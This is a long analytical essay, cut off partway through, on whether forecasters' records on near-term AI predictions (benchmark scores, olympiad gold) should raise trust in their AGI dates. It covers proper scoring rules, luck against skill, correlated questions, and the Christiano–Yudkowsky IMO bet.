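# Judging AGI timeline forecasts by the same forecasters' near-term predictions about AI

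## AGI dates that cannot be scored and predictions that can

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a common name for AI that could do most or all of the mental work people do, though there is no agreed definition. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters keep publishing dates for its arrival, ranging from next year to the second half of the century. Nobody can check these dates yet. But the same people have also made smaller predictions, such as the score an AI would reach on a mathematics test by a given December, or whether one would earn a medal at a school olympiad, and many of those have come due. Many people put more trust in the AGI dates of forecasters who got the smaller predictions right, usually without stating the assumptions this requires.

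### What an AGI date is

An AGI date is a forecaster's stated year, or probability distribution over years, for the arrival of AGI as that forecaster defines it. The distribution is the full forecast, and a single year summarizes it. That year is usually, but not always, the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes human experts during 2027. They added a note that November to clarify that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Such a gap is normal because AGI can arrive decades later than expected but only a few years sooner, which gives the distribution a long right tail and makes its median later than its peak.

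Dates from large surveys also depend on the analyst's judgement. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI researchers answered in 2016, 2022 and 2023, asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that an analyst must then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and merge the curves into one. Analysts can do both in more than one way, and the headline year depends partly on their choices.

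A forecast of when AGI will arrive can't be scored for years, and even then one result may barely separate good forecasters from bad ones. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gave a 60% chance by January 2030, and 80% by January 2035, of a milestone called the Automated Coder. This is an AI for which a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If no such AI exists by January 2030, that would hardly refute Halstead's forecast, which gave that outcome a 40% chance. A more doubtful forecaster who had given it 70% would do better, but only by a factor of 70 to 40, and that comparison would have taken more than three years.

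### Two sets of dates from 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with top records in tournaments of mostly geopolitical questions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the spring 2026 round. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running the system must also cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. AGI counts as existing once more than half of the panel's members agree that it does.

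The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was slightly earlier, at 2047. If we drop the assumption that agreement happens and treat the expert panel as one person, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, and AGI becomes more likely than not by about 2057.

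The AI Futures Project's dates are much earlier and are for different milestones. In the spring, two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the Automated Coder (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By November the group had changed its forecasts again. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They gave a probability of between 35% and 65% that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually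 all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

Some of the gap is only a matter of wording. A Superhuman AI Researcher could exist inside one company, be very expensive to run and be useless to an accountant, so it could arrive in 2027 without making the LEAP experts wrong about 2050. Wording alone can move a date by decades. In the 2023 round of the researchers' survey, the median year was 2047 for machines able to do every human task and 2116 for machines able to do every human occupation, though the two descriptions seem to cover much the same abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complained that people discussing timelines are often talking about different things, from a system with a given ability to the moment when human decisions stop mattering.

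Different definitions explain only part of the gap. TED-AI is at least as demanding in ability as LEAP's AGI, yet the lowest figure in the AI Futures Project's range is 35% before 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about 20% by 2039. These forecasts are compatible only if a system better than top experts at nearly everything might take more than a decade to go on sale at an affordable price. The LEAP experts answered six months before METR's estimate, and some may have changed their forecasts since, but this still looks like a real disagreement about how AI will develop.

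The two groups face uneven tests over time. If 2027 ends without TED-AI, an author who gave it a 65% chance of arriving by then loses some standing at once. The LEAP experts would lose a great deal of standing if AGI arrived that soon, but very little if it didn't. If governments or companies impose a serious slowdown, the early dates may never be scored, because their authors assumed no such slowdown.

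### Predictions that resolve

A near-term prediction is a forecast about AI capability that resolves within about five years. A forecast question resolves when it is settled according to its written criteria, which are the main difference between a prediction and a remark. The forecast horizon is the time between making the forecast and its resolution.

Many near-term predictions are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. One benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of difficult mathematics problems with known answers. The writer Benjamin Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He later reported that AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd had expected faster progress than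 most of the panel.

Predictions about competition mathematics are easier to score because the answer is yes or no. One public prediction was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school pupils, by 2025. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so in summer 2025 with 35 points out of 42, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the prediction as a hit.

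METR's task time horizon, a common measure of AI coding ability, is the length of the software tasks that a model completes at a set success rate, measured by how long they take people. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about it in the same survey that produced the 2050 date. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was an hour and a half, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The question does not resolve until 31 December, but most of the expected increase had happened in under three weeks.

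The experts made two forecasts in the same sitting, one looking eight months ahead and the other about 24 years ahead. By the second week of May, it was already fairly clear that the eight-month forecast had been too cautious. How should that affect our opinion of the 24-year forecast?

### The inference in four steps

People already judge AGI forecasts by the forecasters' earlier predictions. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed "previous forecasting successes" among the influences on their scenario. Past errors can also count against a forecast. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reported AI researchers' median of 2047 but noted that their estimates had historically been too pessimistic, including about when AI would write simple Python code. Sometimes there is no record to use. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit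 for making a prediction at all, but wished it had also made intermediate predictions that could be checked before the date it gave for powerful AI.

To get from a forecaster's near-term record to extra weight on that forecaster's AGI date, one needs all of the following:

1. Whoever scored the near-term predictions scored them fairly.
2. The score reflects skill and not luck.
3. The skill lasts over a much longer forecast horizon.
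4. The near-term question bears on AGI.

Fair scoring is hard even with honest graders and clear numbers, because the result depends on how the grader averages the predictions and which statements count. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared real progress with their own scenario. They got about 65% of the predicted pace when they averaged over categories of prediction and 75% when they averaged over individual predictions. Todd also graded some figures from a March 2025 essay, while admitting that they had never been formal forecasts.

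A good score may still be luck, and this is more likely with AI predictions than the number of questions suggests, because the outcomes tend to rise and fall together. Todd missed badly on FrontierMath and on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and traced many such misses to the same uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue. Todd's forecasts often fell between the two possibilities. Someone who had assumed the fast trend would continue would have done better on both benchmarks and several other questions by being right about one thing, so ten successes of that sort should count as closer to one than to ten.

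It is not yet known whether forecasters who are accurate over short horizons are also accurate over longer ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament on existential risks. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, its organisers listed the relationship between short-run and medium-run accuracy among the things they hope to learn when the questions about 2030 resolve. By medium-run they mean five to eight years, which is still far short of 2050. Todd, answering comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, gave superforecasters' 2022 AGI estimates little weight, partly because they had earned the title by predicting near-term political events, and that skill might not carry over to the distant future of a new technology. AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on traditional questions, but Alexander (2026)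 wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how that success declines on less traditional ones.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, challenged the link between the near-term question and AGI in the case of METR's estimate. Tadepalli argued that faster progress at Anthropic is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but that many people with late AGI dates never disputed this. They doubt the next stage, from automated research to AI that beats experts at everything, because they expect a shortage of data from fields outside AI research to hold it back. METR's report has no bearing on that stage. The objection is a good one, and it would apply equally if AI research had turned out slower than forecast. Links can also be closer than forecasters assume. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers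 and having new mathematical insights, and so gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution that AI had found to one such problem, the Navier–Stokes problem.

Someone who is 80% sure of each of the four steps, and treats them as independent, should be about 41% sure that all four hold. In practice the steps fail partly rather than completely, so a forecaster's record usually deserves partial credit.

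### Evidence about the world and evidence about the forecaster

We can learn from a resolved prediction whether AI is moving faster or slower than people expected, and whether the forecaster judges well. Who predicted what doesn't matter for the first question. FrontierMath stood at 94% in September 2026, and that result means the same thing for AI whether forecasters foresaw it, guessed it by luck, or missed it.

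A single event can be evidence both about AI progress and against a forecaster's model. When METR published its estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, less than three months old, had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They moved their dates earlier in response, and they also looked for what was wrong with the model.

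The result of a near-term prediction is evidence about both the pace of AI progress and the skill of the forecaster, and the two can support different AGI dates. In an invented example, a benchmark score stands at 20%. Nine members of a panel of ten expect it to reach 35% within a year and put AGI at about 2035. The tenth, Mara, expects 70% and puts AGI at 2055, because she thinks problems with known answers are the easy part. A year later the score is 71%. Progress was faster than the nine expected, which should push them towards dates before 2035. But Mara's prediction was the most accurate, which favours her later date. How to weigh these depends on how she got her 70%. If she understood why AI companies would do so well on problems of that type, the same understanding supports her view that the benchmark is a poor guide to AGI. If she guessed, her accuracy is no reason to favour her date,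 and only the faster progress should count.

Since 2025 the situation has mostly been the reverse of Mara's. Progress has been fast, and the people who expected that have tended to have early AGI dates, so the progress itself and these forecasters' records both favour earlier dates. This makes it easy to count one fact twice. Someone might move their own date earlier because of the FrontierMath result, then move it earlier again, towards the date of a forecaster who had predicted that result. The second move is justified only if the forecaster's record shows good judgement beyond the belief that AI would progress fast.

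## Scoring near-term predictions and telling skill from luck

To tell whether a forecaster's record shows good judgement, we have to score it and then ask how easily a worse forecaster could have got the same score by luck. The scoring formulas are simple, but ruling out luck often takes more predictions than a forecaster has made about AI.

### Scores for yes-or-no questions

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of q. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is

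(q − x)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% always scores 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. A perfect log score is zero and all others are negative. Conventions for the squared-error score differ. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, add up the squared errors for both possible answers, so a 75% forecast of something that happens scores 0.125 in their study and 0.0625 by the squared-error formula above.

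Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some rules that look just as sensible are not proper, and *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute error, |q − x|, as an example. Suppose a forecaster believes an AI has a 70% chance of winning a medal. The expected absolute error from reporting q is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which is smallest when q is 1, so the forecaster does best by pretending to be certain. The expected Brier score, 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², is smallest when q is exactly 0.7.

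The Brier and log scores differ most when an event happens that forecasters thought nearly impossible. Todd's 7% chance that AI would solve a famous open problem by the end of 2027 has a Brier score of 0.86 and a log score of −2.66, now that AI has solved one. A forecaster who had said 1% would have a slightly worse Brier score, 0.98, but a much worse log score, −4.61. A forecast of 0% would have a log score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts could raise. The log score is also useful because, as MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?*, independent events give the same total whether one scores them separately or together.

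### Scores for numeric forecasts

Most benchmark questions ask for a number. One way to score a full probability distribution is to cut it into yes-or-no questions (will the result be at most 10%, at most 11%, and so on) and add up the Brier scores. This gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, describes as the integral of the Brier scores at every threshold:

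CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ x])² dt

Here F(t) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of t or less, x is the actual result, and 1[t ≥ x] is 1 when t is at least x and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better, and the rule is proper, as the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) explains. For a forecaster who gives a single number with no spread, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result.

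By this measure, a single-number forecast can score worse than a guess made with no knowledge. Todd's 32% for FrontierMath, treated as certain, scores 62 points, its distance from September's 94%. Someone who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly from 0 to 100% would have had a better score of about 28.

Forecasters often publish a range instead, such as an 80% interval, which they think has an 80% chance of containing the result. Counting how often the intervals contain the result tests calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. But the test is imprecise. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20 independent 80% intervals, between 13 and 19 of them will contain the result about 96% of the time. The test is also easy to cheat, by giving four absurdly wide ranges for every absurdly narrow one.

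A proper scoring rule for intervals removes the incentive to cheat, because forecasters do best by giving the range they believe has the stated chance of containing the answer (*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, 2018). The standard interval score adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, and lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance between the answer and the nearest end of the range. Suppose one forecaster says 30 to 60 and another says 45 to 55. If the answer is 50, they score 30 and 10, so the narrow range wins. If it's 62, they score 50 and 80, so the wide range wins.

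### What a score has to beat

Someone who always forecasts the base rate will get a Brier score of 0.09, which looks excellent, on events that happen one time in ten, but 0.25 on events that happen half the time. MacKay therefore recommends comparing every score with that of a "forecaster to beat", but warns that even this doesn't make scores from different sets of questions comparable. Two people with different AGI dates need to have answered the same questions before we can say whose near-term predictions were better.

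Whether an AI forecaster looks skilled can depend on the baseline. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 20% to 40% last year. A forecaster predicts 55% for this year, and the result is 62%, so the forecast missed by 7 points. Assuming no change would have missed by 22 points, but extending last year's trend would have given 60% and missed by only 2. AI scores nearly always rise, so beating a no-change baseline shows little more than that the forecaster noticed this. Trend extrapolation is much harder to beat. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that simple trend extrapolations beat all the human experts in a study of expert political forecasts from 1987 to 2003.

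Without stated probabilities, it's hard to say what baseline to compare a forecaster's record with. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, given without probabilities, and grades the previous ones. It has graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The report argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the events were unlikely, and that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". That is reasonable, but 33 hits is a remarkable result if the forecasters thought each event had a 20% chance, and a poor one if they thought 90%.

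### Predictions that nobody can score fairly

Vague wording makes the problem worse. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%, depending on context. They also describe two standard excuses for a wrong forecast, that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually.

The second excuse is especially tempting in AI, where it's often true. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades public forecasts, including Aidan McLau's 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about eight months after the deadline. If McLau had said only that AI would "soon" solve such a problem, admirers could now call the forecast a success. Because McLau gave a date and a probability, we can say that the forecast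 was wrong and give it a Brier score of 0.36, which is bad but not disastrous.

Even a numerical prediction is hard to score if people disagree about what the number measures. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. A grader who counted lines might have scored it differently.

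The results also depend on who makes the predictions and who selects them for scoring. Taylor found that forecasts about 2025 had mostly overestimated AI, but warned that people who make striking predictions about the next year or two tend to be those who expect a lot from AI. Ben Garfinkel, who criticised Eliezer Yudkowsky's record in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), acknowledged that how he had found his examples was relevant to how much weight they deserved, and that he had left this out of the original post.

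In April and May 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probabilities, twice moved their date for an early form of AGI several years closer. Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, mocked them, writing of a life spent watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) objected that he was implying a track record he didn't have. Jotto999 argued that a real one needs predictions published in advance, wording clear enough for people to agree on the result, explicit probabilities, and enough forecasts to rule out luck or cherry-picking. Yudkowsky had not published a probability distribution of his own for the question. He had said elsewhere that he feared his stated probabilities would be "stupider" than his intuitions, and Jotto999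 replied that he couldn't know whether his intuitions were any good without testing them.

Many of the replies were critical. Kokotajlo said that Yudkowsky had never claimed a great forecasting record, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical one on Metaculus, but he admitted that he had little record to show for it and that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over him. Rob Bensinger argued that Yudkowsky was only saying that one estimate was wrong, which doesn't require being a better forecaster in general. On this view, Metaculus's move towards Yudkowsky was a small piece of evidence in his favour, even without exact numbers.

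Yudkowsky claimed a success. In April he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, and he said this implied that it would fall again. It did fall a month later. Eli Tyre answered that if it hadn't, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, pointed out that a five-year drop at some point in three years was likely anyway. The Metaculus date later went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September, and then back to 2038, so moves of that size were not unusual in either direction.

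Yudkowsky had also said that he came off better than the economist Robin Hanson in their old debate about how AI would develop. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the debate claim by claim. He thought Yudkowsky had done better on the power of general methods over specialised engineering, but worse on whether a very small team could suddenly overtake the world, since AI projects had become billion-dollar efforts. Others disputed this assessment. Neither debater had given probabilities, so who did better depended on which claims each reader thought important.

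Jotto999 was right that none of this amounts to a forecasting record. Bensinger was also right that weak evidence still counts, provided it gets little weight. Even people who publish clear probabilities seldom fully meet Jotto999's standard, because ruling out luck takes so many forecasts.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose the true chance of an event is 30%. One forecaster says 30%, and another says 40%. If the event happens, the second forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.13 (0.36 against 0.49). If it doesn't, the first forecaster's is better by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). On average the first forecaster gains

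0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

per question. But each result swings the gap by 0.2 one way or the other, which gives it a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.09. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average gap is 0.09/√n. For an expected gap of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, n has to be about 340.

With only 20 questions, the worse forecaster finishes ahead 23% of the time and ties another 16%. MacKay gets similar figures. For events with a true chance of 50%, he finds that someone who is always off by 10 percentage points has a 16% chance of beating a perfect forecaster over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his department's 2010 World Cup forecasting contest by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

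Bigger disagreements show up much sooner. If one forecaster is exactly right and the other is off by d, the number of questions needed is about 16p(1 − p)/d², where p is the true chance. If the forecaster in the example above had said 70% instead of 40%, they would usually fall clearly behind within about 21 questions. A short record is therefore enough to identify someone who is badly wrong about AI, but not to rank two people who are both roughly right.

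Choosing the best forecaster from a crowd is harder than comparing two. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 forecasters, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many less accurate ones happened to err in the direction of the actual outcomes. When Aldous made even the best contestants fairly inaccurate, good ones won more often. The simulation unrealistically assumed that each person's errors were independent of everyone else's, but its result is still a reason for caution when someone picks out the one person who "called" recent AI progress from the thousands who made predictions.

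All these figures are valid only if the questions are independent, and AI questions usually aren't, as Todd's misses showed. For example, reasoning models, which AI companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, began to appear in late 2024 and soon raised scores in mathematics, science and programming together. Taylor partly blamed them for her failed prediction about a word puzzle.

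There is a standard correction for correlated questions. If every pair of questions has a correlation of r, then n questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 20 questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 20/10.5, or about two. Asking more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the formula can never give more than 1/r. A thousand benchmarks correlated at 0.5 would still be worth only two independent questions, and at a correlation of 0.1 the limit is ten. To match the 340 independent questions in the example, the correlation would have to be below 0.003.

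This is only a rough guide, because real questions are not all equally correlated. Scores on two mathematics benchmarks in the same year are much more closely related than a benchmark score and a decision on chip exports. Ten predictions spread over several years and subjects can therefore be better evidence of skill than fifty about one year's model releases.

### When most surprises go one way

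If AI keeps moving faster or slower than people expect, the outcomes of near-term predictions will be correlated, and the scores will mostly rank forecasters by how optimistic they are about AI progress, regardless of their judgement on anything else.

An invented example shows how. Three people answer 20 questions about whether AI will pass certain thresholds in a year. The optimist says 80% to everything and the pessimist says 20% to everything. The third, a careful forecaster, says 70% for ten questions and 30% for the other ten, and is right that the first ten are likelier. In a fast year, all ten of the likelier events happen and so do six of the others. In a slow year, only four of the likelier ones happen and none of the others do. Their average Brier scores would be:

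| Forecaster | Fast year | Slow year |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Pessimist | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Careful forecaster | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The careful forecaster never wins, despite being the only one who can tell the questions apart. It's possible to see this by splitting the Brier score into three parts, a standard method that MacKay sets out:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

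Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, and it is 0.16 in both years. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. In the fast year, the optimist has zero resolution and zero calibration error, for a score of 0.16. The careful forecaster has a resolution of 0.04 and a calibration error of 0.09, for a score of 0.21.

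The optimist deserves credit for being right about something as important as the speed of progress, but only once. Being right about speed doesn't show that the optimist understands the order in which abilities will arrive, which may matter more for an AGI date. Aldous found a similar effect in a simulation where half the contestants overestimated every probability and half underestimated them all. Near-perfect forecasters tended to win if the outcomes were balanced, but when most outcomes happened to go the same way, some of the biased contestants overtook them.

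Whether real AI surprises have mostly been in one direction depends on what one counts. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of forecasts from Metaculus in 2019 and published an analysis of them in June 2023, by which time 69 of the 111 questions had clearly resolved. For each question, the analyst checked where the true value fell in the crowd's probability distribution. Over all the questions together, the true values were spread evenly from the bottom of the distribution to the top, as they should be for an unbiased crowd.

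The results differed by category. AI had improved faster on benchmarks than the crowd expected, but computing power and the number of AI papers had grown more slowly than expected. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than expected, though that could have been chance. A forecaster who was more optimistic than the crowd about everything would have been more accurate on benchmarks but less accurate on much of the rest.

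Most of the tournament's questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The analyst also doubted that some of the non-benchmark questions had much to do with AI progress, since many of the supercomputers in one ranking mostly run scientific simulations. The crowd's forecasts were not very good either. They averaged a log score of 0.70, where zero is the score for spreading the probability evenly, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on Metaculus. When the crowd guessed too high, it was often far off. In those cases, the true value was more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of the crowd's distribution than between the tenth percentile and the median, while in a well-calibrated forecast it would be only a quarter as likely.

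The tournament shows that AI forecasts don't have to err in one direction. It is less reassuring about the records people use to judge AGI dates, because those are mostly benchmark predictions, the one category where the crowd had clearly been too cautious.

Surprises like these could support either an earlier AGI date or a later one. Eli Lifland and a commenter discussed this in 2022, after AI had beaten expectations on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The commenter thought that if the forecasts had all been too slow, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. But the commenter also suggested that repeated errors were a reason to distrust detailed models of AI and rely more on how long technologies usually take, which pointed to a median of about 35 years.

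Lifland was wary of drawing strong conclusions from a few results. A 2021 analysis of Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters made the opposite error and expected more AI progress than occurred. He thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh that evidence. He had still moved his median earlier, to about 2050, partly because of MATH. In hindsight this looks too cautious, since by 2026 he expected the Automated Coder around 2030, though that is a different milestone. It was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, when the surprises did not yet form a pattern.

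### Whether skill lasts from year to year

If good scores were mostly luck, the best forecasters in one year would usually score about average the next. Most of the evidence on this comes from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015, with hundreds of questions about world politics and economics. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers.

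Some forecasters were consistently better than others. Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 forecasters on 199 events over two years, and found their skills "surprisingly consistent over time". The project also took the top 2% of forecasters each year, called them superforecasters and put them in teams. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the superforecasters did not fall back towards the average the following year. Kokotajlo is more cautious, reporting that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65 across all forecasters.

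The superforecasters' success is harder to interpret because they worked in teams and had a flattering title to live up to. Either able teammates or the title might have offset a decline that would have shown that some of them had been lucky. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet tested how well the same people would have done without the label.

Other measures of stability are lower. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of the research, reports correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between forecasters' rankings in successive seasons of the same project. The correlations were 0.25 and 0.18 in prediction markets, where participants trade on outcomes and are ranked by their earnings. In a later tournament, the correlations between different sets of questions were 0.36 for one group of participants and 0.54 for another.

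The highest figure in the review, 0.75, comes from 515 forecasters whose questions the researchers split into random halves. Each half had only about 21 questions per person. The earlier example needed 340 because its two forecasters were only 10 percentage points apart. In a large crowd, some people are far worse than others, and a couple of dozen questions can be enough to show it. The halves also came from the same seasons, so each person's habits and free time didn't differ between them. Predicting next year's performance is harder, and closer to what we need when judging an AGI date.

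A correlation of about 0.4 means that if a forecaster finishes one standard deviation above average this season, the best guess for next season is about 0.4 standard deviations above average. Some of the lead reflects real skill, but more than half of it is likely to disappear. This correlation comes from tournaments with over a hundred questions a season, on subjects from oil prices to elections, where one event seldom settles many answers. An AI forecaster with 20 benchmark predictions from a single fast year has a much shorter and less varied record, so we should expect even less of the lead to last.

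## Turning a score into a weight: the Christiano–Yudkowsky olympiad bet

Once we know that one forecaster has done better than another, we still have to decide how much more weight to give the better forecaster's AGI date. People usually decide this by feel, after the results are in. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are a rare exception. They gave different probabilities for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and more than three years before the result, Christiano published how much credit each of them would earn.

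### The two forecasts

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky argued online about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Christiano expected fairly smooth progress, while Yudkowsky thought trends could easily break. Each believed that past events supported his side, so Christiano pressed for predictions they could check later. Yudkowsky named several things he thought more likely under Christiano's view than under his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years, but these would take too long to settle. They found one disagreement with a deadline. Yudkowsky thought AI might suddenly get much better at proving theorems, and Christiano doubted it.

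The olympiad has six problems, and contestants get four and a half hours on each of two days to solve them. The IMO Grand Challenge was to build an AI that could win gold under similar conditions. Christiano first gave this less than a 4% chance by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky heard that Metaculus gave it about 8%, doubled that, and said "at least 16%". Christiano then looked through ten years of problems and found that four correct answers out of six had been enough for gold more often than he had thought, so he raised his forecast to 8%. He also gave a separate 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth, at one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano set out all these numbers in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022.

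The two men never quite agreed on the wording. In Christiano's version, an AI had to win gold at one of those four olympiads and had to be built before that contest. Yudkowsky had asked only for the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", because the Grand Challenge also required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest, and he didn't want to predict whether they would. Under Yudkowsky's wording, an AI finished in December 2025 might count if it could solve olympiad problems it had never seen. Christiano had sometimes used the end-of-2025 deadline too, as in a comment on *OpenAI Solves Some Formal Math Olympiad Problems*, where he gave his forecast as "<8% by end of 2025".

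Traders argued about the difference on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market about the bet. The market's creator ruled that confirmation from either Christiano or Yudkowsky would settle the market. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote on Manifold that he would concede if an AI built by 15 July solved enough problems for gold within the time limits, with no partial credit. He would have said 10% instead of 8% if companies had been allowed until December to attempt that summer's problems.

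### The result

In the end the wording hardly mattered. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems within the contestants' time limits and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. Three former medallists had graded the proofs for the company, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025). Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score. Google had entered officially, and the IMO certified its result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). According to a later comment under Christiano's post, the Manifold market resolved yes "with Paul confirming".

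Neither model solved problem 6, which was the hardest by Christiano's definition. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, thought this kept the outcome from being "super clear cut", because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem. But we can score gold and the hardest problem separately, because Christiano gave a probability for each. He lost on gold. His 4% for the hardest problem looks good, but it earns him nothing against Yudkowsky, who never gave a number for it. If Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have gained very little, because both would have thought failure very likely. Several AI systems got perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad, as *Hurtling Through 2026* (2026) reports, but that was a year too late to count.

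An AI had already reached silver-medal standard in 2024, though it took longer than the time limits allowed. Yudkowsky got no credit for this either. Christiano had written in advance that bronze or silver was much more likely than gold, with perhaps a 20% chance, and that Yudkowsky would get credit for those results only if he made his own forecasts.

### One bit if he wins, an eighth if he loses

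Christiano's post promised Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit" for a gold medal. A bit of credit is a doubling of one forecaster's weight relative to another's. The number comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing one's mind in response to evidence. Suppose an observer treats the two men's views as rival hypotheses and gives each a weight. When the result comes in,

new weight ratio = old weight ratio × (Yudkowsky's probability for that result ÷ Christiano's)

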